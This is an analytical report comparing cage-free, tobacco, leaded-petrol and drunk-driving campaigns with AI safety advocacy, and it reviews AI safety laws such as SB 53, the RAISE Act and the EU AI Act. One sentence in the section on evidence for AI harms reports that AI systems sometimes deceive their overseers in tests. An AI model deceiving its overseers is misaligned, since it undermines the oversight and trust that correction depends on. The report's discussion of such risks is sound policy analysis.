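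These rates also give every company the same weight, however many eggs it buys. If nine small chains that buy a million eggs each keep their pledges, and a supermarket that buys 100 million breaks its own, the fulfilment rate is 90% but only 8% of the eggs are cage-free. This matters because large buyers such as Walmart, Kroger and Target are among the companies that backtracked. A researcher cited by Faunalytics estimated that about 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free for companies to meet their pledges. Although many companies broke theirs, the actual share rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, which is a large gain for the hens and a little over half of the necessary change.

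No reliable total exists for abandoned pledges, because many companies drop them quietly. Open Philanthropy found that Albertsons and Marriott still reported progress but had removed their promise to reach 100%. Other companies keep the pledge only in regions where it is easy to meet. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever, among other companies, in August 2025. Unilever has since said it will end its global commitment, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%.

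Renewed pressure can get a company to recommit to a pledge it has delayed, though the gain may be small. Faunalytics counts the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize's recommitment to going cage-free by 2032 as a success. But Open Philanthropy reports that the company had already delayed its 2025 deadline by seven years, which also makes it 2032. The campaign may have won a firmer promise but not an earlier date.

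The Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat, has gone much worse. Companies had kept only 6% of these pledges overall, 35% in Europe and 1% in North America, and 76% of the companies with deadlines by 2025 had not reported any progress. Cost alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to Faunalytics, the commitment raises production costs by 6% to 22%, and cage-free housing by at least 8% to 19%. But the commitment has five requirements instead of one, including slower-growing breeds, which producers resist most, and the campaign is younger. The whole Dutch industry has adopted an even stricter standard, apparently because farmers, processors and supermarkets worked together.

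### Laws against cages and fur

Voters have supported farm animal welfare more reliably than supermarkets have. Advocates have put at least six statewide measures on the treatment of farm animals on US ballots. Massachusetts voters rejected a broad measure in 1988 by more than two to one. Voters in Florida (2002), Arizona (2006), California (2008 and 2018) and Massachusetts (2016) then approved limits on cages and crates, with between 55% and 78% of the vote. Five out of six is about twice the pass rate for initiatives in general, but advocates could choose states and wording that polled well.

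Measures that would have closed farms or slaughterhouses did far worse. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. In 2024 voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms by about 85% to 15%, and Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses. Berkeley voters approved a ban on large farms, but the city had none. These results fit Gamson's finding that groups seeking to displace their opponents usually lose.

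California's 2018 measure, Proposition 12, goes further than most farm animal confinement laws because it also bans the sale in California of eggs, pork and veal from animals closely confined in other states. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2023. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to override such laws, but none had passed by the end of 2025. The federal government sued California over its egg rules in July 2025. According to Open Philanthropy, Arizona's governor delayed her state's ban on eggs from caged hens by seven years. Advocates who win a law therefore have to keep defending it.

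A ban on selling caged eggs can solve a pricing problem that supermarkets' cage-free pledges do not. Supermarkets often said they had broken their pledges because cage-free eggs were too expensive. In 2025 Open Philanthropy found that Target's cheapest cage-free eggs cost $4.69 a dozen in Chicago, against $2.99 for caged ones. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents a dozen more than caged eggs. Where stores sell both kinds, they can charge extra to shoppers who care about hens, but a ban makes cage-free eggs the basic product.

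Fur is the clearest legislative success. Britain banned fur farming in 2000, and more than 20 European countries have since banned it or begun to phase it out. World production fell from about 140 million animals in 2014 to about 20 million in 2023. Campaigning contributed to this decline, but so did changing fashion, weaker demand in China and Covid outbreaks on mink farms. The industry was also small and sold a luxury that most people never bought.

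### The European cage ban

The European Union banned the barest battery cages from 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which have slightly more space, a perch and a nest. In 2018 campaigners launched a petition to end caged farming, and about 1.4 million people signed it. In June 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. The petition's organisers sued in 2024. In court, the Commission argued that its timetable was indicative and not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*.

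The court ruled against the Commission on 25 November 2026, but its decision was narrow. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the Commission broke its duty by failing to publish a new timetable. The judges did not order the Commission to propose a ban, and the duty lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act. The institute worries that the Commission will respond to future petitions without giving dates.

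In July 2026 the Commission promised new rules for hens and chickens raised for meat by the end of the year, and for pigs by July 2027, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). Its work programme for 2027 then left out all three. The poultry rules might be missing because they are due in 2026, but that can't explain why the pig rules are missing too.

A popular and cheap reform can take two decades even with an explicit promise behind it. A leaked draft on poultry would give existing egg producers 12 years to convert, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). The Commission expects to present the proposal on 9 December. If governments and the European Parliament agree in time for it to take effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040, 22 years after the petition began. The Commission estimates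 that egg prices would rise by about half a per cent.

### More animals than ever

Animal welfare campaigns have not reduced animal farming overall. Farmers slaughtered about 40 billion chickens in 2000 and more than 75 billion in 2023. In Gallup's polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023. Population growth and rising incomes, especially in Asia, account for most of the increase in farming. The increase might have been slightly larger without the campaigns, but any effect is too small to see in the totals.

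Public opinion hasn't been the main obstacle for animal welfare campaigns. Open Philanthropy points out that for more than a decade, about 95% of Americans have told pollsters that the care of farm animals matters to them, while most still buy products from factory farms. Campaigners have done best when a company or a law changed the product, so that shoppers didn't have to choose. Even so, the largest American farm-animal groups spent only 7% of their resources on influencing legislation, according to *Which institutional tactics can animal advocates use*.

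### What Sentience Institute learned from five movements

Sentience Institute, an American research group, studied older movements to learn how to help farmed animals and other beings that people tend to exclude from moral concern. It wrote case studies of the British campaign against slavery, the Fair Trade movement, and the American movements against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, Harris (2021) combined these five case studies with others by outside researchers and looked for recurring findings.

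He concluded that animal advocates should put less effort into persuading individuals to change their diet and more into changing institutions, using a wider range of tactics. He also advised them to look for ways to bypass public opinion, focus less on salience and watch for unintended effects of small reforms. He argued that new movements should build a credible, professional base before trying a broader range of tactics.

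Campaigns against the death penalty show that bypassing public opinion can bring lasting change but also risks a backlash. Britain's parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s although most people wanted to keep it, and the change lasted. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Within four years, 35 states had passed new death penalty laws, and the Court allowed executions to resume.

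Enriched cages, a small reform for egg-laying hens, may have slowed the larger shift to cage-free farming. Canadian egg producers have moved largely to enriched cages, and only 18% of the country's hens are cage-free, according to Faunalytics. In the EU, enriched cages still hold about a third of hens, and the producers who own the cages now want years to recover their investment. A weak AI testing law could do similar harm if companies built their procedures around it and then resisted anything stricter.

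Sentience Institute's *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* explains that the institute chose cases for their similarity to the movements it wanted to advise. That makes each case more relevant, but cases chosen this way can't produce a success rate. Looking for patterns across cases is safer than relying on one, though five are still very few. If a tactic makes no difference and each of the five movements has a 50% chance of using it, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the successful movements, and only those, used it. Comparing 64 such tactics would produce an average of two perfect matches by luck. The conclusions are best treated as ideas to test against larger samples. The advice to work on institutions is fairly well supported, since the cage-free campaigns achieved far more than appeals to eat less meat.

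### What carries over to AI developers

Cage-free campaigns can make progress even if they fail with many companies. Thousands of companies buy eggs, so a group can start with the easiest targets, and each pledge that a company keeps helps some hens, whatever Walmart does. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Suppose five of them promise not to build some dangerous kind of system, and each has a 64% chance of keeping its promise. If those chances are independent, there is only an 11% chance that all five will keep it. Even if each has a 92% chance, the chance that all five will is 66%. Companies also watch one another, so if one broke its promise, the rest would probably be tempted to do the same.

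Having few targets also helps campaigners, as it did with CFCs, because one victory can cover a large part of the industry. Secondary targeting could also work, because AI developers depend on business customers, investors and suppliers of computing power. But a supplier that earns billions from a developer has more to lose by helping campaigners than a hotel chain has by changing which eggs it buys.

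How much a demand requires of a company matters at least as much as the number of companies. The better cage-free rates are a fair guide to small concessions, such as publishing a safety plan. The 6% for the Better Chicken Commitment may be a closer guide to promises to change several parts of how a company builds its systems. A pause in training stronger systems resembles a demand to farm fewer animals, on which campaigners have made no visible progress.

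An auditor can check a food company's pledge about eggs by counting them, and outsiders could check almost as easily whether an AI company published a test report before each release. A promise to stop development if the risks become unacceptable is much harder to check, because the company itself judges the risk. Companies have broken many pledges that anyone could check, so they will probably break promises like this more often.

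The record of animal welfare campaigns understates the prospects of AI safety advocacy in one respect, because people who fear harm from AI can vote, sue and boycott on their own behalf, which hens can't. This advantage may be modest, because people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI may keep using it, much as people who care about hens keep buying caged eggs.

A voluntary safety commitment by an AI company shares the main weaknesses of a cage-free pledge. The company writes the terms, can usually change them without legal penalty, and has to make the sacrifices later, when competitors may be gaining on it. Cage-free pledges at least name a year, so anyone can see when a company has missed its deadline. AI commitments often apply only once a system reaches some level of ability, and a company can redefine that level before its systems reach it. Campaigners could ask for dated intermediate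 steps, as the Humane League does with companies that have missed their egg deadlines.

A donor also has to account for both the chance of winning a pledge and the chance that the company keeps it. If a campaign has a 70% chance of winning a pledge, as in the German figures, and the company has a 30% chance of keeping it on time, as with the egg pledges due in 2025, the chance of getting the promised change on time is 21%.

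## What do public-health campaigns show, and where does the comparison fail?

Unlike hens, smokers and the parents of children killed by drunk drivers can vote and sue. Public-health campaigners could also cite official statistics on deaths. Even so, they often waited decades for results. After the US government declared in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, the share of American adults who smoked took about 40 years to halve.

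### Tobacco since the 1950s

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, 16 American states banned the sale of cigarettes out of concern about health, young smokers and moral decline. All had repealed their bans by 1927, according to McDaniel and Malone (2020), in *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*.

The modern campaign against smoking began with medical evidence. By the early 1950s, several studies had found that lung cancer patients smoked more than similar people without the disease. In 1954 the American Cancer Society announced results from a study of 180,000 older men, in which heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers. Researchers also found that the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. According to the CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), cigarette consumption dipped slightly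 in 1953–54 and then rose sharply.

In 1964 a committee appointed by the U.S. Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Others had said so before, but the committee explained its criteria for inferring a cause and answered rival explanations in detail. Campaigners could now cite an official finding, and they won a series of limited concessions.

| Year | What campaigners won | What the companies kept | Adults who smoked |
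|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Warning labels on packs | States could not require stronger labels | 42.4% |
| 1971 | No cigarette commercials on television or radio | Advertising in print and on billboards | |
| 1987 | A ban on smoking in restaurants in Aspen, Colorado | Smoking in restaurants in most other places | 28.8% |
| 1998 | A $206 billion settlement with 46 states, and limits on marketing | An end to those states' lawsuits | 24.1% |
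| 2003 | A World Health Organization (WHO) treaty | The United States never ratified it | |
| 2009 | Federal power to regulate tobacco | The regulator may not ban cigarettes | 20.6% |

The smoking rates come from Medical Xpress' *Glance* (2014). By 2025, 9.1% of U.S. adults smoked cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

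Smoke-free laws spread from towns to states. At the end of 2001, 14 years after Aspen's ban, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*. More than half of states now have one. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* finds that states have often adopted tobacco policies only after a critical mass of their communities had done so. One reason may be that each town's experience gave legislators evidence that restaurants could survive a ban.

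Limits on flavoured tobacco spread similarly in California. After the state raised its tobacco tax in 2016, the share of local jurisdictions with such limits rose from 1.3% to 25.8%, according to *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions before and after enactment*. Those jurisdictions contained 47% of the population. A statewide ban took effect in 2022.

AI campaigners can only partly copy this, because a company blocked in one town can train its systems in another. States are better placed than towns because they can set conditions for companies that do business in the state.

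The 1998 tobacco settlement ended lawsuits in which states sought to recover the cost of treating smokers. Tobacco companies raised prices to pay for it, which discouraged smoking, but states spent most of the money on things other than tobacco control.

More than 180 countries have joined the WHO tobacco treaty, which commits them to measures such as advertising limits, health warnings and smoke-free public places. They could go ahead without the United States because, as with limits on CFCs, each country gets most of the health benefits itself. A ban on superintelligence would need the United States to take part.

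It is hard to say how much campaigners contributed to the fall in smoking, but California can be compared with the country as a whole. In 1988 its voters approved a cigarette tax of 25 cents a pack, part of which funded an anti-smoking programme. The state's adult smoking rate fell by 38% by 2006, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*. The national rate fell by 28% between 1987 and 2009, a slightly longer period. California's larger fall suggests that the tax and the programme helped, although Californians may already have been turning against smoking faster than other Americans.

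The campaign against smoking is unfinished. The number of tobacco users worldwide fell only from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025). Stobbe (2026) reports in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* that the Trump administration eliminated the federal office on smoking and its advertising campaign.

Britain has gone further than most countries. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they get, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. Adults who already buy cigarettes legally can continue to do so. A ban on AI systems more capable than today's would also leave people with the products they already use. But investors in AI developers are counting on future systems, so the companies would probably fight the ban just as hard.

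### How the industry delayed action

In December 1953 the heads of the major American tobacco companies met to agree on a response to studies linking smoking to cancer. With help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up a research committee and published a "Frank Statement" professing concern for public health. The committee's first scientific head publicly cast doubt on the evidence. According to the CDC, the companies for decades denied the harm, paid for research that drew attention away from cigarettes, and sold new products that they implied were safer.

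According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, the tobacco industry tries to defeat proposed rules or, failing that, to delay or weaken them. It also tries to prevent future laws, overturn existing ones and avoid complying with those that remain. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco got a voluntary advertising code in place of a planned law.

For an industry, preventing future laws can be especially effective, because one win can stop many campaigns. Tobacco companies sought state laws that barred towns from passing stricter rules, a tactic called pre-emption. They also tried for more than two decades to change the rules for ballot initiatives, partly through a front group that posed as a neutral research centre, according to *When tobacco targets direct democracy* (2014). A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI would be pre-emption on a larger scale.

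*Combatting tobacco industry lobbyists in public health* (Matheny, Tegen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tobacco industry still had 236 registered federal lobbyists in 2023, three-quarters of them former government employees. But companies sometimes give way. In 2018, Altria, which makes Marlboro in the United States, decided not to oppose laws raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. According to *Adoption of Tobacco 21*, the industry's support in some states ranged from sending letters to reportedly drafting the bill. Helping to draft a bill also gives a company a chance to weaken it.

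AI companies would find it easier to argue for delay than tobacco companies did. By the late 1950s, tobacco companies had to dispute something most specialists considered settled, whereas AI experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But some heads of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe, and campaigners can quote them.

### How often do health measures pass?

Some researchers have counted health proposals that failed as well as those that passed.

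| Proposals | Cases | Health side won |
|---|---|---|
| All state ballot measures on tobacco, 1988–2006 | 42 | 76% |
| Tobacco tax increases among those measures | 20 | 70% |
| State ballot measures to raise tobacco taxes, 2012–2018 | 8 | 13% |
| South Korean obesity bills, 2006–2024 | 53 | 30% |
| American state bills on childhood obesity, 2003–2005 | 717 | 17% |
| State and local proposals to end tobacco sales, 1969–2020 | 22 | 9% |
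| Californian bills to tax sugary drinks, 2001–2018 | 11 | 0% |

The first two rows come from *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph. The 76% includes four weak smoking restrictions that the industry had put on the ballot and voters rejected. Ten states voted on at least one tax increase in those years, and seven of them passed the first one, so repeated attempts don't explain the high rate for taxes.

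The success rate then fell sharply. Ballotpedia's *Tobacco and cigarette taxes ballot measures* lists eight binding votes on tax increases from 2012 to 2018, and only California's, in 2016, passed. That list is incomplete, and three of the eight votes were in Missouri, which had also rejected increases in 2002 and 2006. The industry was also spending heavily. Altria spent more than $17 million to help defeat a measure in Montana in 2018, according to KFF Health News, and was the main funder of a $16 million campaign that defeated one in Colorado in 2016. In 2020 it spent nothing against increases in Colorado and Oregon, and both passed.

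A larger study also links opposition spending to defeat. WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* describes an analysis of 448 state ballot measures from 2010 to 2024, in which each extra $1 million of opposition spending was associated with an 8–10% fall in the odds of passing. About 70% of the healthcare measures passed, compared with 63% of the others. These rates are well above the 41% for citizens' initiatives, probably because they include measures that legislatures put on the ballot.

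Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a measure with a 70% chance has odds of 2.33. Cutting those odds by 9% for each million dollars of opposition spending leaves 0.47 after $17 million, or a 32% chance. This is only an illustration, because companies spend most where they expect a close vote, and a million dollars buys more advertising in Montana than in California. But the pattern fits the lobbying data, in which money seemed better at preventing change than producing it. The starting estimate for a ballot measure that AI companies spend millions to defeat should therefore be well below 70%.

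Proposals that impose little on industry also do better in legislatures. According to *Patterns of Childhood Obesity Prevention Legislation in the United States*, states adopted 37% of bills on walking and cycling paths, but only 13% of those on school nutrition standards and vending machines. They adopted 53% of resolutions, which usually have no legal force. *Longitudinal policy surveillance of state obesity legislation in California, 1999–2020* gives an adoption rate of 44% for bills and resolutions combined. The South Korean figure, from *Trends and Contextual Factors Related to Obesity-Related Legislation*, includes six bills that became law as part of a committee's alternative.

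A run of failures can be weak evidence about a campaign's later chances, as taxes on sugary drinks show. KFF Health News' *Soda Tax Succeeds In Berkeley, Fizzles In San Francisco* reports that more than 30 American cities and states had tried and failed to pass one before Berkeley, California, succeeded in 2014. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 30 failures in a row would still happen about 4% of the time. At least 116 countries now tax such drinks, though UN News (2026) reports that the taxes remain low in many regions.

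The drinks industry responded in California by spending more than $7 million on a ballot measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise any tax, according to *Examining the Role and Strategies of Advocacy Coalitions* (Garibay, Burke and colleagues, 2023). The industry withdrew the measure after legislators agreed in 2018 to ban new local soda taxes until 2031. Eight of the 11 statewide bills never got out of committee, even though more organisations supported the bills than opposed them.

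Proposals to end tobacco sales are the closest match to an AI ban, and only 2 of 22 (9%) succeeded, both in wealthy Californian cities, Beverly Hills and Manhattan Beach. Some of the other 20 were hardly serious attempts, such as the one in Worcester, Massachusetts, which came from the mayor's ten-year-old son. Health groups opposed several of the proposals, usually because nobody had shown that a ban would reduce smoking. Groups that prefer testing laws could raise the same objection to an AI ban.

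### Leaded petrol and drunk driving

Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital with convulsions, and five died. Sales paused in 1925, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and almost all petrol contained lead until the 1970s. The UN Environment Programme links leaded exhaust to heart disease, strokes and developmental delays in children.

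In the 1970s American car makers began fitting catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins the converters, so the industry needed unleaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but 117 countries were still using it less than 20 years before the worldwide phase-out ended, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). Algeria used up the last stocks for cars in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths of 1924.

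The campaign against drunk driving got results much faster. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a driver with earlier drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter in California. The state toughened its penalties the next year. In 1984 Congress told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose some of their federal highway money, and by 1988 all of them had done so. Drunk drivers were involved in about half of American road deaths in 1982 and about a third by the mid-1990s. The campaign doesn't explain all of the decline, since drunk driving also declined in Canada, where the drinking age stayed at 18 or 19.

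The victims of drunk drivers were easy to identify, and so were the people to blame. Lead in petrol harmed nearly everyone slightly, and no parent could prove that it had slowed a particular child's development. Visible victims weren't enough on their own, though. Newspapers reported the refinery deaths widely, but the companies could answer that safer factories would solve the problem.

The burden of compliance and the strength of the opposition probably mattered more. Drunk driving was already illegal, no industry openly defended it, and tougher penalties barely affected sober people. When campaigners later asked for a lower blood-alcohol limit, restaurants and alcohol sellers fought back, and Congress did not press every state to adopt it until 2000. The victims were still just as visible, but businesses now expected to lose customers. With lead, policy moved faster once a powerful industry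 wanted the change. Three cases can't establish how much each factor matters, but these changes within the same campaigns are better evidence than a comparison between cigarettes and cars.

### Which AI harms have this kind of evidence?

Some AI harms already have victims who can testify. People have used AI to make fake sexual images of real women and girls. In 2025 Congress required websites to remove such images on request, and only two members of the House voted against the bill. Parents have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, with support from a mother whose 14-year-old son had died the year before. Like drunk-driving laws, these laws passed quickly and threatened little of the affected companies' main business.

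Even for these harms, the evidence is weaker than it was for smoking. A lawsuit can show what a chatbot wrote to one teenager, but not how many suicides chatbots cause or prevent. Researchers would need to follow large numbers of users and similar non-users, as the American Cancer Society did with smokers.

The most severe AI risks have no record of deaths comparable to tobacco's. For biological weapons, researchers can test whether people with AI help do better at relevant laboratory tasks, which measures what an attacker could do but not how often anyone would try. For loss of human control, researchers can show that systems sometimes deceive their overseers in tests, but they can't compare death rates between countries that have and haven't lost control of an AI system. The success rates for tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws are therefore too high for campaigns based on these risks. Campaigners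 may not get evidence as strong as the tobacco studies unless a catastrophe happens.

Waiting also makes advocacy harder. In 1959 a group of leading scientists wrote that people would have regarded the evidence against smoking as "beyond dispute" if cigarettes had been new, with no addicted users or large industry. AI safety advocates likewise face more resistance each year as businesses and consumers come to depend on more capable systems.

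Health regulators also dealt with a finished product. A cigarette does no harm to the public until someone buys and lights it, so a government can act through taxes, labels and rules about where people smoke. An AI system could cause damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. A law that applied only to systems on sale would miss that danger, and one that covered training would have to regulate a company's research, for which tobacco laws offer little guidance.

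Finally, health campaigners could try again after losing. Colorado's voters rejected a tobacco tax increase in 1994, approved one in 2004, rejected another in 2016 and approved one in 2020. People died because of the delays, but cigarettes had changed so little that each new tax still addressed the same problem. An AI safety group that lost a vote and won ten years later would probably need a very different law by then.

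## What has AI safety advocacy won and lost so far?

AI safety groups in California failed to get a bill enacted in 2024. They won a law a year later, but it requires much less of developers than the 2024 bill would have. More broadly, advocates have helped win several laws since 2023 that require AI developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but no government has agreed to pause or ban the development of more capable systems.

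The table lists 12 demands that AI safety groups made or backed. The last column is a judgement about the groups' counterfactual effect on each win.

| Date | Demand | Position in December 2026 | Advocates' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Nobody paused | – |
| September 2023 | Federal licences for American developers | Congress never passed it | – |
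| October 2023 | Reports to the US government on large training runs and safety tests | President Biden ordered it; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Moderate |
| 2023–24 | EU rules that make developers test the most capable models | In force | Moderate |
| 2024 | Californian rules on testing and shutdown (SB 1047) | The governor vetoed it | – |
| 2025 | Published safety plans in California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Large |
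| 2025–26 | Published safety plans in New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large |
| September 2025 | An international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 | No agreement | – |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | No government has adopted it | – |
| Early 2026 | Published safety plans in Utah | The bill died | – |
| 2026 | Safety plans with outside audits in Illinois | Takes effect from January 2027 | Large |
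| November 2026 | A court order to stop five companies developing new models | Undecided | – |

### From SB 1047 to outside audits

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test them for dangerous abilities, keep the means to shut them down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

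Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so the first bill's scope probably wasn't the main obstacle. The burden on companies changed much more than the scope did. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". The bill requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but sets no standard that their plans must meet.

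SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. The law's strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

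New York's RAISE Act was also weakened, but after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it that December, and the law firm Fisher Phillips calls the result narrower and less punitive. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

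The final text is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office can write further reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is a small step towards covering harm that occurs before a product goes on sale.

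Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. They could catch a developer that broke its plan, but not one whose plan promised very little.

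Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same systems across the country. About a fifth of the country's population lives in these states, so a company can't easily avoid them.

Safety groups deserve much of the credit for these laws. They sponsored both California bills, and legislators copied much of SB 53 into the later laws. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the New York bill's sponsors say that technology companies and investors spent millions trying to block or weaken it. This is the sponsors' own account, but the cuts to the bill suggest that the lobbying had some effect.

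The laws have probably changed companies' legal duties more than their behaviour. Sixteen AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic, one of the largest developers, endorsed SB 53. But *TIME* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The state laws allow a company to weaken its safety framework, but it has to publish the change and can be fined for not following the rest.

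The White House intervened early in Utah. In February 2026 it told legislators that it opposed a bill to make developers publish safety and child-protection plans, and the bill died. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the administration also strongly opposed state AI laws like the one in Illinois. But Democrats run Illinois and had little reason to defer to a Republican president.

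### What Europe delayed

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with voluntary codes, but the binding rules survived. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with promoting the requirements on testing and transparency. Their contribution was probably moderate, because the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, before most of today's safety groups existed, and the release of ChatGPT did much to put general-purpose models on the agenda.

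In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the act, the rules on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU. The European Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley.

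This was a smaller defeat for people who worry mainly about catastrophe. The EU didn't postpone the duties on the most capable models, and on 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained full power to enforce them, as ComplexDiscovery notes. It is still unclear whether the Office will use that power against a large American company.

### Keeping Congress from overriding the states

Advocates have also had to defend the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried to add a similar one to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in December.

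President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one and threaten the state's funding.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill that combined a three-year freeze on state laws with new federal rules. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about advanced AI. The bill would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

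In July the same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is hard to count as a win or a loss. If it passed with strong audits, advocates would have their first federal law on advanced AI, but if it replaced the Illinois law with something weaker, they would be worse off. Unfinished bills die when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

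In the lobbying model of Baumgartner and colleagues, defenders of existing policy have a 29% chance of holding out for two years when the administration wants a change. Opponents of pre-emption have held out for about a year and a half, but safety groups were a small part of that coalition. Governors and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their own powers, and child-safety groups and musicians wanted to keep particular laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Senate might well have voted the same way without any lobbying from safety groups.

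### Pauses, bans and a lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the pause letter in March 2023. In it, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No laboratory or government complied.

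The letter may still have helped put AI on the political agenda. Governments held their first international summit on AI safety that November, though ChatGPT's popularity might have led to one anyway. The letter seems to have had little effect on the wider public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

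Advocates have not won licensing either. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body, but Congress never enacted the plan.

Two later appeals were more ambitious. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Governments have not done so. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, but no government has adopted the ban.

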